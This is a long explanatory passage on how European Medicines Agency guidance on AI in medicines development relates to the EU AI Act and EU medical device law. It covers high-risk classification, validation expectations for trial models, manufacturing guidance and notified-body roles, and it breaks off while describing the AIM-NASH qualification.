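# European Medicines Agency guidance on AI and how it fits with the EU AI Act and medical device law

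## Which laws and bodies govern AI in medicines and medical devices?

Several European Union (EU) laws govern artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine. Medicines law covers drugs and the evidence that companies submit for them. Device law covers instruments, software and tests that have a medical purpose. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI systems in all sectors and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under medicines law, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines and advises the European Commission, the EU's executive, on authorising them. It also publishes guidance on the AI that companies use to develop, make and monitor medicines.

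Three tools show why the same rules do not fit all AI in this field. The first is a model that a drug company uses to screen candidate molecules. EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026), an annual survey of AI in medicines regulation, describes such tools, which predict how a drug will interact with its target in the body and help to optimise its design. The model produces a shortlist for the laboratory. No public authority approves the software. Patients do not depend directly on its output, and a poor candidate should still fail in later testing.

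A tool called AIM-NASH affects regulatory decisions more directly. It helps pathologists read liver biopsy scans and judge the severity of MASH, an inflammatory liver disease, in clinical trials. According to EMA's *Artificial intelligence*, the agency's human medicines committee decided in March 2025 to accept trial evidence that the tool generates under a pathologist's supervision, the first such decision on an AI tool. Medicines regulators take an interest in the tool because errors in the data it produces may make a drug look better or worse than it is.

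Another use is a program that reads a patient's test results and recommends a dose to the doctor. EMA's *2024 AI Observatory report* (2025) includes "precision dosing" among the uses that regulators have discussed. An error here can reach the patient the same day. Such software will usually be a medical device, so its manufacturer needs a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, before selling it. It is also the only one of these three uses with a clear route to the AI Act's strictest duties.

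### Authorising a medicine, certifying a device

Nobody can market a medicine in the EU without a marketing authorisation from the regulatory authorities, as the patient education organisation EUPATI explains in *Legislative documents governing medicines regulation*. Many new medicines go through the centralised procedure, which uses a single application for the whole EU. EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) assesses applications for human medicines, and its Committee for Veterinary Medicinal Products (CVMP) assesses those for veterinary medicines. The Commission then decides whether to grant authorisation. National medicines authorities authorise most other products and supply much of the expertise for EMA's committees and working parties.

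The decision concerns the medicine, and AI is relevant only to the extent that it helped to produce the evidence, the product or the safety monitoring. CHMP issued a qualification opinion for AIM-NASH, which is a formal view that a method is acceptable for a stated use in medicines development. Such an opinion does not license the software for sale or determine whether it is a medical device.

Devices reach the market by another route. Regulation (EU) 2017/745 (MDR) covers medical devices, and Regulation (EU) 2017/746 (IVDR) covers in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples taken from the body. The manufacturer must show that its product meets the law through a procedure called conformity assessment. It can generally do this alone for the lowest-risk devices. For higher-risk devices, it must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation that audits the manufacturer's quality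 system and, depending on the device, reviews the technical file. If satisfied, the notified body issues a certificate, and the manufacturer may then affix the CE mark.

A public authority decides whether a medicine may be sold, but for most higher-risk devices the decisive check before sale is made by a notified body, a certifier that the manufacturer hires. National authorities supervise the notified bodies and police devices on the market, but they do not normally license individual products. This difference is long-standing. In its 2012 proposal for what became the IVDR, the European Commission described the diagnostics law then in force as a system in which regulators did not authorise tests before sale and manufacturers assessed most tests on their own responsibility. The IVDR kept certification but gave notified bodies a larger role.

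Member states, not EMA, designate notified bodies. Article 31 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2017), the IVDR, requires any state that wants to designate a notified body to appoint an authority that assesses, designates and monitors such bodies. Article 35 of the MDR, reprinted in MedDeviceGuide's *Notified Bodies*, sets the same rule for medical devices. The Commission counted 51 notified bodies under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR in its proposal to revise device law, which is available from the Council of the EU.

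EMA has a limited role under device law. It gives technical and scientific support to the expert panels that notified bodies must consult on certain high-risk devices, according to its overview of medical devices. It also advises on companion diagnostics, the tests doctors need to decide which patients can use a particular medicine safely and effectively. According to EMA's *Companion diagnostics ('in vitro diagnostics')*, if the medicine falls under the centralised procedure, the notified body must obtain EMA's scientific opinion on whether the test and the medicine suit each other, though the notified body still issues the certificate.

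### How the AI Act is built

The AI Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a short list of practices, and its main duties, which cover matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and monitoring, apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Transparency duties apply to certain other systems. For example, chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which are large models that developers use to build many different applications.

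How the AI Act applies to medicine depends mostly on its definition of high-risk. The *Article 6* page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can qualify as high-risk.

One runs through Annex I, a list of EU product laws that includes the MDR and the IVDR. An AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions together:

- it is itself a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product;
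- that product must undergo conformity assessment by a third party, which for devices means a notified body.

The dosing program would be a product in its own right. Software inside an infusion pump that stops the flow when it detects a fault would be a safety component. A device that the manufacturer may lawfully certify without a third party does not meet the second condition, so it is not high-risk by this route even if it runs on AI. The AI Act therefore relies on the risk classes of device law instead of setting up its own, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states explicitly.

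Annex I of the Act has two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, which include the MDR and IVDR. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products under Section B, such as aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery, and each sector's own legislation is meant to cover the rest.

An AI system can also count as high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the areas covered: biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Some entries concern health, including emergency patient triage and health insurance pricing. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption never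 applies to systems that profile people.

Annex I of the AI Act does not include medicines law, and the Commission's draft guidelines treat that list as exhaustive. Drug development is not an Annex III area either. A model that screens molecules, or one that scores biopsies in a trial, is therefore not high-risk merely because it helps develop a medicine. It is high-risk if it is also a device that needs a notified body. Lawyers have read the Act the same way. Sidley's *European Regulator Clarifies Guidance on the Use of AI* says the Act regulates "only a small subset" of life-science AI, and Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* expects most AI used during the life of a medicine to fall outside the high-risk requirements.

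EMA uses the terms "high patient risk" and "high regulatory impact" for AI that deserves closer scrutiny in its own field. LexBlog's *EMA adopts reflection paper on the use of artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that EMA first wrote "high risk" and changed the wording to avoid confusion with the AI Act. A tool that falls under either EMA term is not necessarily high-risk under the Act.

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, set the current dates when it amended the Act in July 2026. Cooley, a law firm, lists these dates alongside the parts of the Act that already apply.

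| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices; duties on staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products, including devices and diagnostics |

A company that sells an AI dosing program in December 2026 must comply fully with device law, but the AI Act's high-risk chapter will not apply for more than another year and a half.

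### Who enforces the AI Act, and EMA's absence from the list

National authorities do most of the enforcement. For products under Section A of Annex I, the European Commission's *Article 74* page says that the authority already policing the market under the sector's own law also does so under the AI Act, unless the member state picks another authority and ensures that the two coordinate. For an AI device, that normally means the device authority. The AI Act gives it powers over high-risk systems, including full access to the documentation and to the data sets the developer used for training, validation and testing. It can also demand the source code, but only when it needs the code to assess conformity and has exhausted other ways of checking or found them insufficient.

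The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. It is also the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions, particularly where a sector has its own supervisor.

None of this work falls to EMA. Article 6 gives it no role in deciding whether a system is high-risk. National authorities designate the notified bodies under the AI Act, as they do under device law, and Article 74 assigns market surveillance to many authorities, from financial supervisors to data protection offices, without naming EMA. Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation on high-risk systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy regulator, must publish the list of EU-level bodies with that right, and its *Artificial Intelligence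 Act* page names three: the EDPS itself, the European Ombudsman and the authority for European political parties.

National medicines agencies that also regulate devices may well enforce the AI Act against device makers. EMA, which works with these agencies daily on medicines, has no such power.

### What each kind of document can compel

An EU regulation is a law that applies directly in every member state, without national legislation to put it into effect. The AI Act, the MDR and the IVDR are all regulations, so companies must obey them and authorities can enforce them.

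EMA's scientific guidelines are not law, but they set out the evidence that assessors expect from companies. A company may take another approach, but it should be ready to justify the choice. If it ignores a guideline without good reason, it risks questions, delay or refusal. EUPATI's *Medicines regulation in Europe* describes how national authorities appoint members to the EMA working parties that draft these guidelines. The guidelines carry weight in practice because the people who helped to write them will often assess the application.

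A reflection paper is more tentative, and regulators tend to use one when a field is changing too fast, or they have too little experience, to set firm expectations. CHMP and CVMP adopted the reflection paper on AI in September 2024. EMA's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the medicinal product lifecycle* says the paper "outlines the current thinking", although that page is labelled "scientific guideline". EMA tells developers to read the paper in the context of EU legal requirements on AI, data protection and medicines. The paper cannot add to those requirements or exempt anyone from them.

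Frequently asked questions (FAQs) rank lowest. They explain how an authority understands a rule or runs a procedure, and the authority can rewrite them at short notice. Companies can use them to predict how officials will act, but courts do not have to follow them.

The Commission also writes guidelines on the AI Act. These do not bind the courts either, but the amended Act requires member states to take them into account when setting penalties. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification for consultation.

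### EMA as a user of AI

EMA also uses AI in its own work. Its search tool, Scientific Explorer, has been in use since March 2024 and helps assessors at EMA and the national authorities find precedents in earlier scientific advice. Since March 2026, it has also helped them find information on initial applications for human medicines. EMA has piloted Microsoft's Copilot assistant too, and the *European Medicines Agency's Data Protection Notice* for that pilot refers to internal guidance for staff on AI tools. The uses that EMA reports for 2025 across the network of European medicines regulators include drafting text, screening the literature for adverse reactions and sorting safety reports.

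In this role EMA is subject to the AI Act like other organisations that provide or deploy AI. The November 2026 version of EMA's *Artificial intelligence* describes the agency's internal governance of AI as "in line with the EU AI Act". The duty to support staff's AI literacy already applies, and EMA and its national partners rolled out general training in early 2026. A search engine for old scientific advice does not obviously fall within any Annex III area. Software that ranked applicants for jobs at EMA probably would, because Annex III covers employment, and the high-risk duties would then apply from December 2027.

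The EDPS supervises EMA and the other EU bodies under the Act and can fine them, under certain conditions, for breaking it. The AI Office's exclusive powers do not extend to AI that EU bodies use. Under Recital 156 of the Act, the EDPS's market surveillance should not affect a body's ability to carry out its tasks independently where EU law requires that independence. The EDPS could therefore examine whether an AI tool at EMA complies with the Act, but it could not replace the scientific judgement on a medicine that EMA's assessors reached with the tool's help.

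## What rules apply to AI used to develop, make and monitor medicines?

Medicines law is the main law that applies to companies using AI to develop, make or monitor medicines. Good practice standards (GxP) for laboratories, trials, factories and safety reporting still apply when a model does part of the work. EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) sets out what this means for AI. EMA says the paper's principles apply at any step from drug discovery to the period after authorisation.

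### Two grounds for scrutiny

EMA applies more scrutiny when an error could have more serious consequences. "High patient risk" covers uses where a mistake affects someone's safety. "High regulatory impact" covers uses that substantially affect a regulatory decision. EMA's example is a model that affects the primary endpoint of a late-stage trial (the main result the trial is designed to measure).

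A tool can meet one description without meeting the other. A model that sets doses in a small early trial puts participants at risk even if regulators give its output little weight. A model that measures tumours on scans after treatment has ended cannot harm those participants, but it could help an ineffective drug reach the market. The risk depends on how a company uses a model as well as on the technology, so the same software may need little checking in one project and a lot in another.

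The company behind the trial, application, medicine or factory remains responsible for the AI it uses. EMA expects it to ensure that every algorithm, model, dataset and data processing pipeline is fit for purpose and meets legal, ethical, technical, scientific and regulatory standards, which EMA warns can be stricter than normal practice in data science. The company keeps this duty when it buys a model from a supplier. If that model carries high patient risk or high regulatory impact, EMA expects the supplier to have provided the technical details through EMA's qualification process for that specific use.

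Companies must assess the risk and regulatory impact of all their AI applications themselves. EMA recommends that they consult regulators whenever the impact on a regulatory decision may be high, and also when no written guidance clearly applies. EMA's Innovation Task Force discusses experimental technology early on, and its scientific advice working parties handle more formal requests. For high-impact uses, consulting regulators during planning may be crucial, because the company cannot easily fix a flawed trial design later.

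### From discovery to safety monitoring

AI in drug discovery can have low regulatory impact if poor performance harms only the developer, for example by wasting its money on badly ranked molecules. If the results become part of the evidence for regulators, the company should follow the stricter principles for non-clinical development (laboratory and animal studies). For non-clinical work, EMA expects existing operating procedures to cover AI too. Companies may refine their models as they go, but a model that informs the design of a first trial in humans may need a pre-specified analysis and testing on new data.

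EMA treats a model that transforms, analyses or interprets clinical trial data as part of the statistical analysis. Using AI in early trials is often low risk, but models that assign treatments or doses are exceptions. Requirements are also stricter when a development programme is so small that the regulatory decision may depend heavily on early data.

EMA is strictest about pivotal trials, the late-stage trials that provide the main evidence for authorisation. For a model that affects the primary endpoint, the sequence is as follows:

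1. The company tests the model on data generated after its development, from a setting or population that represents the intended use.
2. It describes the data processing and the models in the statistical analysis plan.
3. It freezes both before it locks the trial database and unblinds the data, that is, before anyone analysing the results learns who received which treatment.
4. If it then makes a change that it had not planned in advance, EMA regards the results as post hoc and unsuitable as confirmatory evidence.

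EMA does not accept incremental learning, in which a model keeps updating itself on new data, in these trials. Such a model might assess the last patient by a different standard from the first. Freezing the model before unblinding also stops a company from trying several versions and keeping the one that makes its drug look best. A company that needs to change the model during the trial must go back to regulators to amend the analysis plan.

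The rules allow more freedom in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of a medicine's safety after authorisation. Models that classify reports of side effects, score their severity or look for warning signals may keep learning, because new reports arrive constantly and there is no blinded comparison to protect. The company must still validate the model and monitor and document its performance. If regulators made a further study a condition of the authorisation, the rules for pivotal trials may apply again, including the requirement to freeze models.

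Some uses raise concerns of their own:

- **Choosing patients or doses.** EMA rates AI that affects a medicine's indication or dosage as both high patient risk and high regulatory impact. The company must define which changes to the tool would alter the approved use and so need regulatory evaluation first. Prescribers need guidance that they can examine critically, and a fallback if the technology fails.
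- **Writing product information.** Humans must closely supervise AI that drafts, translates or edits these texts, because language models produce plausible errors. The company checks the text before it submits it.
- **Manufacturing.** EMA refers companies to existing international guidelines on quality and risk management while regulators revise the manufacturing rules.

### How EMA expects companies to test a model

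Much of the technical advice aims to prevent a model from performing better in testing than in use. A model can "overfit", meaning it learns quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. Developers therefore set aside a test dataset and evaluate the finished model on it once. If they change the model after a poor result, EMA requires a completely new test dataset, because the old one has influenced the design.

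Information can leak unintentionally from the test data into development. For example, the same patient may appear in two clinical databases, or the developers may already know how earlier studies turned out. EMA therefore wants models with high patient risk or high regulatory impact to be tested on newly acquired data, especially opaque models used in late-stage trials.

EMA prefers performance measures that are less sensitive to imbalance between classes, and gives the Matthews correlation coefficient as an example. If 99% of cases are negative, a model that always predicts negative is 99% accurate but never identifies a positive case. The coefficient's numerator is (true positives × true negatives) − (false positives × false negatives). This model has no true or false positives, so it scores zero however common the negatives are.

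EMA prefers models that people can interpret. It may accept a "black box" model if the developer shows that transparent models do not perform well enough or are not robust enough. The developer must then describe the model's architecture, training and tests, provide a plan for monitoring it, and should use methods that indicate which inputs drove a result. Once a model is in use, the company should watch for declining performance and know in advance when and how to suspend it. It should also examine whether an attacker could extract personal data from the model, since large language models in particular can memorise their training data.

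### Does the AI Act apply to these tools?

The AI Act contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes AI "specifically developed" and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on an AI system before it is placed on the market or put into service. This second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation.

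A model that a drug company builds solely to find new molecules fits the exclusion in Article 2(6) well. The exclusion in Article 2(8) helps developers of AI more than its users. It covers a start-up that is still training a biopsy-scoring model, but does not clearly cover a drug company that uses the finished product in a trial. The start-up may also lose the exclusion if its unfinished model helps choose treatments for trial participants, because of the limit on real-world testing. If a tool is not excluded, the Act's ordinary categories decide which duties apply, and the tool is not necessarily high-risk.

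The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA), which represents research-based drug companies, reads the exclusions broadly. EFPIA (2024) argues that AI used solely for medicines research and development is exempt from the Act. Even without the exemption, it says, most such uses would not be high-risk, because the software is typically not covered by the product laws in Annex I or the uses in Annex III. EFPIA has an interest in this reading because it wants EMA, rather than the authorities under the AI Act, to oversee AI in medicines development.

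The Act's text supports a narrower view of the exemption. Under Recital 25, which EFPIA cites, any other AI system used for research remains subject to the Act. A general-purpose chatbot that helps to write a trial protocol was not "specifically developed" for science. The Act also does not define scientific research, so it is open to dispute whether the exemption covers the whole of a commercial trial run to obtain an authorisation. Interoperable Europe, an EU website, reports that stakeholders have asked for more detail on the exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and the development of medical products.

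Factories and safety departments can rarely rely on the research exclusions, because software that inspects vials on a production line or sorts reports of side effects is doing routine work. This software usually falls outside the high-risk duties for EFPIA's second reason, which is that the annexes don't list it. Annex III covers critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply, but not medicine factories.

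A few uses could still be high-risk under the AI Act. AI that inferred emotions from participants' faces in a depression trial could fall under the Annex III entry on emotion recognition, unless the research exclusion applied. A system that allocated tasks to factory staff according to their behaviour could fall under the entry on employment. The Act's transparency duties can also apply to tools that are not high-risk, such as a chatbot that collects reports of side effects from patients.

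AIM-NASH, the liver biopsy tool, shows how EMA's categories differ from the Act's. If its scores help determine whether a drug meets the primary endpoint of a late-stage trial, it has high regulatory impact under EMA's definition. Under the Act, it could be high-risk only if it were a medical device that needed assessment by a notified body, which is unlikely if the sponsor uses the scores only to analyse the trial and not to manage patients' care. EMA would then examine the tool closely, but the Act's high-risk duties would not apply, even if the research exclusion did not cover it.

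### The AI Act in the reflection paper, and changes since the draft

EMA tells companies to read the paper together with EU legislation on AI, "including the AI act and AI liability directive", but does not explain how the paper's categories correspond to the Act's. The glossary describes the Act as awaiting enactment, although it had entered into force the month before the paper was published. The Commission has since withdrawn its proposal for the liability directive. The paper also cites the 2023 proposals for new EU pharmaceutical legislation. EMA welcomed the publication of the final legislation on 3 December 2026.

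The earlier draft, EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2023), mentioned only EU "principles on AI" and did not name the Act in the main text. It defined AI as systems that display intelligent behaviour. The final version uses the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the AI Act also adopted, and drops the "high-risk" label.

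EMA also narrowed several demands. In the draft, it expected companies to make the full architecture, development logs and training data available for any model generated for a clinical trial. Under the final text, regulators may request these if the use could carry high patient risk or high regulatory impact and EMA has not already qualified the method for that use. EMA had also asked companies to test any model on new data before using it in a pivotal trial, but the final text limits this to high-impact settings. However, EMA explicitly extended responsibility to trial sponsors and manufacturers, and added the expectation about bought-in models.

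These changes did not fully satisfy industry. A month after EMA adopted the paper, EFPIA still called it disproportionate to require such material in applications. It argued that disclosure could expose trade secrets or patient data, and that a drug company may have no right to share a supplier's code. EFPIA accepts that regulators need enough technical detail to judge a model's effect on the evidence. A summary may often provide enough detail, but an assessor who suspects that test data leaked into training may need to see the logs and the data.

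### Guidance in preparation

In January 2026 EMA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) jointly published ten guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development. They include a risk-based approach, a clearly defined context of use and management of the model throughout its life. EMA confirmed in its notes of a February 2026 meeting with industry that the principles apply to both human and veterinary medicines. Companies at that meeting asked for more practical help, such as templates, checklists and worked examples. Regulators replied that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context.

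The most concrete new text is draft Annex 22 to the EU guide on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which inspectors use when they check factories. The Commission opened a consultation on it in July 2025. For critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allows only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. It rules out models that keep learning, generative AI and large language models for these uses. The draft allows generative AI for less critical tasks if qualified staff check its output.

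This is stricter than the reflection paper, which does not bar any type of model from manufacturing. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments. According to EMA, industry wants regulators to permit generative AI even in critical uses if companies manage the risks. The regulators took no position and passed the request to the colleagues revising the annex. In February they expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026, but by June the expected date was early 2027.

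The table shows the programme as of June 2026. It is based on EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of the Network Data Steering Group, which coordinates data and AI work among European medicines regulators, and on EMA's notes of a June meeting with industry.

| Document | Expected timing |
|---|---|
| Annex on computerised systems in clinical trials | Mature draft in late 2026 |
| EMA-FDA glossary of about 50 AI terms | Last quarter of 2026 |
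| GMP Annex 22 on AI in manufacturing | Publication in early 2027 |
| Questions and answers on AI in pharmacovigilance | Public consultation in spring 2027 |
| Guidance on AI in clinical development | Concept paper first; completion in 2027 |

Regulators were still discussing whether to write guidance for non-clinical studies. They chose a question-and-answer format for the pharmacovigilance guidance so they can add to it as experience grows. In early results from their survey, regulators and companies ranked human oversight as the most critical topic.

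Several groups are drafting guidance at once, so their documents could contradict each other. On 16 June 2026 the steering group endorsed an AI guidance coordination group, which will oversee a common roadmap and look for duplication, inconsistencies and gaps. One early task is to align Annex 22 with planned general guidance on good machine learning practice. According to the minutes, the group's role is limited to coordination, and EMA's scientific committees remain responsible for adopting guidance.

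Regulators and companies met again on 5 October 2026 to discuss AI innovation and data exchange between systems, according to ICT&health's *Europe seeks common ground on AI in drug regulation*. EMA and the national agencies scheduled a larger AI and Data Forum for 12 and 13 November, and had invited industry to give technical feedback there on the clinical development guidance.

### The proposed Biotech Act

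EMA currently writes guidance on AI on its own initiative. Article 31 of the European Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would legally require it to do so. The guidance would cover a medicine's whole life, from pre-clinical research to monitoring after authorisation, including the authorisation procedures. EMA would have to draft, update and publish it in consultation and agreement with the Commission, including the AI Office, which helps to enforce the AI Act and currently has no formal role in EMA's guidance on AI.

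Other articles of the proposal concern trusted environments for testing AI, data quality and AI in clinical trials. The steering group expected the proposal to affect its own work mainly in guidance it had already planned, and EMA decided to start work on it before the law is adopted. Companies have asked what legal status the question-and-answer document on pharmacovigilance would have under the Biotech Act. According to EMA, regulators said only that the document would contribute to the guidance the Act requires.

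In June 2026 the Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments, were still negotiating the proposal. That month the Council agreed its position on an accompanying directive, which the Cyprus News Agency (CNA) describes as covering genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs, not AI. Ministers remained divided over a longer monopoly period for some drugs, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026). That dispute could delay the AI provisions too.

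## When is an AI tool a medical device, and who checks it?

Whether software counts as a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do, not on whether it contains AI. The manufacturer states this purpose in the labelling, instructions and sales material. The manufacturer must then work out whether the purpose is medical and concerns individual patients, which risk class the software belongs to, and whether a notified body must check it. The answers also determine whether the software is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act.

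### A medical purpose for individual patients

The main guide to the first test is the *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025), known as MDCG 2019-11. It comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which consists of representatives of all member states and is chaired by the Commission. The group's guidance is not legally binding. It revised this document in June 2025, and Sobande (2025), writing for the regulatory consultancy Emergo by UL, found no substantive changes, although the revision uses the term "medical device artificial intelligence" for the first time.

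A program is a medical device if it does more than store data, transmit it or run a simple search, does so for the benefit of individual patients, and has a purpose included in the legal definition, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. Software for epidemiological studies is not a device because it doesn't process data for the benefit of individual patients. Software with no medical purpose of its own can still fall under device law if it controls a hardware device.

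The model that screens candidate molecules fails this test because it does not serve any particular patient, while a program that reads a patient's record and warns the doctor of a drug interaction passes. According to MDCG, the risk of harm is irrelevant at this stage, so a program is not a device merely because its errors would be dangerous. A program can be a device even if it only does simple arithmetic. EFPIA (2024) discusses an EU manual under which a calculator that estimates kidney function to help decide on dialysis is a device of at least class IIa. Both device regulations cover only products for humans, so a program that calculates doses for animals is not a medical device.

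The source of the data determines which regulation applies. Software that uses only results from in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests, falls under the IVDR. If it also uses data from other devices, such as scanners, the manufacturer must assess which data contribute most to the intended purpose.

### From device class to high-risk AI

The MDR has four classes, from I (lowest risk) to III (highest). Rule 11 sets the class for most software:

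- Software that provides information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa.
- It moves to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose variations could put the patient in immediate danger.
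- All other software is in class I.

The last category is small because MDCG considers the first generally applicable to all software with a medical purpose. The manufacturer chooses between classes IIa, IIb and III based on the harm that would be reasonably likely if the software's information were wrong. Software that also controls a hardware device cannot be in a lower class than the hardware. The IVDR has its own classes, from A (lowest risk) to D.

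In June 2025 MDCG and the Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents member states under the AI Act, published a joint FAQ on how the Act fits with medical device law. The table follows the one in that FAQ (MDCG, 2025), and OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) clarifies the row on sterile class A tests.

| Type of AI device | Notified body involved? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
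| MDR class I, in general | No | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI products (no medical purpose, but similar risks), with some class I exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A, not sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| Devices that a health institution makes and uses only in-house, under Article 5(5) | No | No |

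A class IIa program stays in class IIa even when the AI Act treats it as high-risk. Since Rule 11 puts little software in class I, most AI devices are high-risk. The AI Omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component", but the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the agreement behind it kept AI devices within the high-risk rules.

A hospital can build an AI program for a serious diagnosis and use it on its own patients without a notified body checking it, provided it meets the conditions in Article 5(5). The same program would be high-risk under the AI Act if a company sold it. MDCG and the Board acknowledged the possible risks of in-house AI and promised further guidance. The AI Act's bans also apply to in-house tools.

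Some software falls under both Annex I and Annex III of the Act. Emergency triage is an Annex III use, but a triage program may also be a medical device that a notified body must assess. In that case, the FAQ advises following only the Annex I route.

The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, published in May 2026, add little for device makers. They confirm the two conditions in Article 6(1), but none of their examples for that provision concerns a medical device. They do usefully clarify that AI supplied as a software update, an add-on or a remote service can also be high-risk.

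The European Commission also interprets "third-party conformity assessment" more broadly than the wording suggests. The Commission includes products that manufacturers may certify themselves only if they apply official technical standards, as with some toys and machinery. This should not affect the table, because the MDR does not make self-certification of class I devices depend on such standards. The draft leaves room for more detailed guidance on individual sectors.

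### One technical file and one quality system

The AI Act requires the manufacturer of a high-risk AI device to draw up a single set of technical documentation covering both the Act and device law. MDCG strongly encourages manufacturers to build the Act's requirements into the procedures they already have under device law. The same applies to the quality management system, meaning the company's written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

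For a dosing program, the existing file would already contain the software design, the risk analysis and the clinical evidence. The manufacturer would add an explanation of where the training data came from, how well they represent the intended patients and what it did about bias. It would also describe the automatic event logs and how a doctor can override a recommendation. The risk analysis would have to cover fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination, as well as health and safety. OpenRegulatory, which sells compliance templates, warns that a good MDR file does not by itself satisfy the AI Act.

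The notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the device procedure, so there is no second certification. For classes IIa and IIb, and for classes B and C under the IVDR, it may review the files for a representative sample of the manufacturer's devices instead of reading every file before a product goes on sale. The FAQ confirms that sampling also applies to high-risk AI.

Software that keeps learning after sale can change without a new assessment if the changes stay within limits that the manufacturer specified in advance and the notified body assessed. The FAQ gives August 2027 as the start date for the high-risk duties, but the AI Omnibus has since moved it to August 2028.

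### What EMA decides

In its final reflection paper on AI, EMA says its remit does not include the power to "qualify or classify software" under the MDR or IVDR. "Qualify" here means deciding whether software is a device, and is unrelated to EMA's qualification opinions. Many comments on the 2023 draft of the paper concerned the relationship between devices and medicines, according to Medtech Insight's *Medtech Industry Weighs In On EMA's AI Regulation Proposals*.

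EMA claims a role in two situations. When a company uses a device in a trial to support a medicine application, EMA helps assess whether the device is adequate to generate the evidence for that application. When the Summary of Product Characteristics would include recommendations that rely on a device, for example on dosing or monitoring, EMA assesses all relevant aspects of using the medicine and device together. It calls the safety and efficacy of a medicine used with an AI application "a matter for medicines regulation", but this does not affect any conformity assessment by other bodies.

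A CE mark is therefore not enough for EMA. A CE-marked device may still have to meet additional requirements in a trial, to protect participants and make the results reliable. A notified body checks whether a dosing program is safe and performs as its manufacturer claims, while EMA must judge whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks when doctors follow the program's recommendations.

### Formal links between EMA and notified bodies

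The law connects the two reviews in a few situations, one of which involves companion diagnostics. If the medicine falls under the centralised procedure, Article 48 of the IVDR requires the notified body to consult EMA about the diagnostic. Citeline's *EMA Explains Process For Assessing Suitability Of Biomarkers With Concerned Medicines* reports that EMA has published guidance on this consultation. Under the IVDR, EMA has 60 days to give its opinion, which can be extended once by another 60. The notified body must give the opinion due consideration when deciding on the certificate. An AI program that reads tumour slides to select patients for a cancer drug could fall under this consultation procedure.

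Article 117 of the MDR covers medicines that form a single product with a device, such as a pre-filled injection pen. When the company applies for authorisation of the medicine, it includes the device part's certificate or declaration of conformity. If it has neither, and the device part would need a notified body's assessment if sold separately, the company must obtain a notified body's opinion that the part meets the MDR's safety and performance requirements. The article could cover AI software built into the pen, but not a separate app.

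EMA also supports the expert panels, which are made up of outside specialists and are separate from its medicines committees. Notified bodies must consult the panels on certain class III implants, certain class IIb devices that deliver or remove medicines (such as infusion pumps), and some class D diagnostics. The panels' views are not binding.

EMA is also seeking feedback on a draft guideline for medicines whose use depends on a biomarker, a measurable sign such as a gene variant, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. According to EMA's *Predictive biomarker assays in the context of medicinal product lifecycle*, the guideline describes what evidence companies should submit on the biomarker and the test that measures it, and how to present them in the Summary of Product Characteristics. EMA's description does not mention AI, but if an algorithm turns a tissue scan into the biomarker result,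 evidence on the test would have to include evidence on the algorithm. The guideline is for companies applying to market a medicine, so it would not change how notified bodies certify tests.

### What EMA accepted in AIM-NASH

EMA can qualify an AI tool without deciding whether it is a medical device, as it did with the first one it qualified, AIM-NASH. The US company PathAI asked EMA in 2021 for advice on developing the tool and submitted its results in June 2023. CHMP adopted its opinion on 27 February 2025, and EMA announced it in March.

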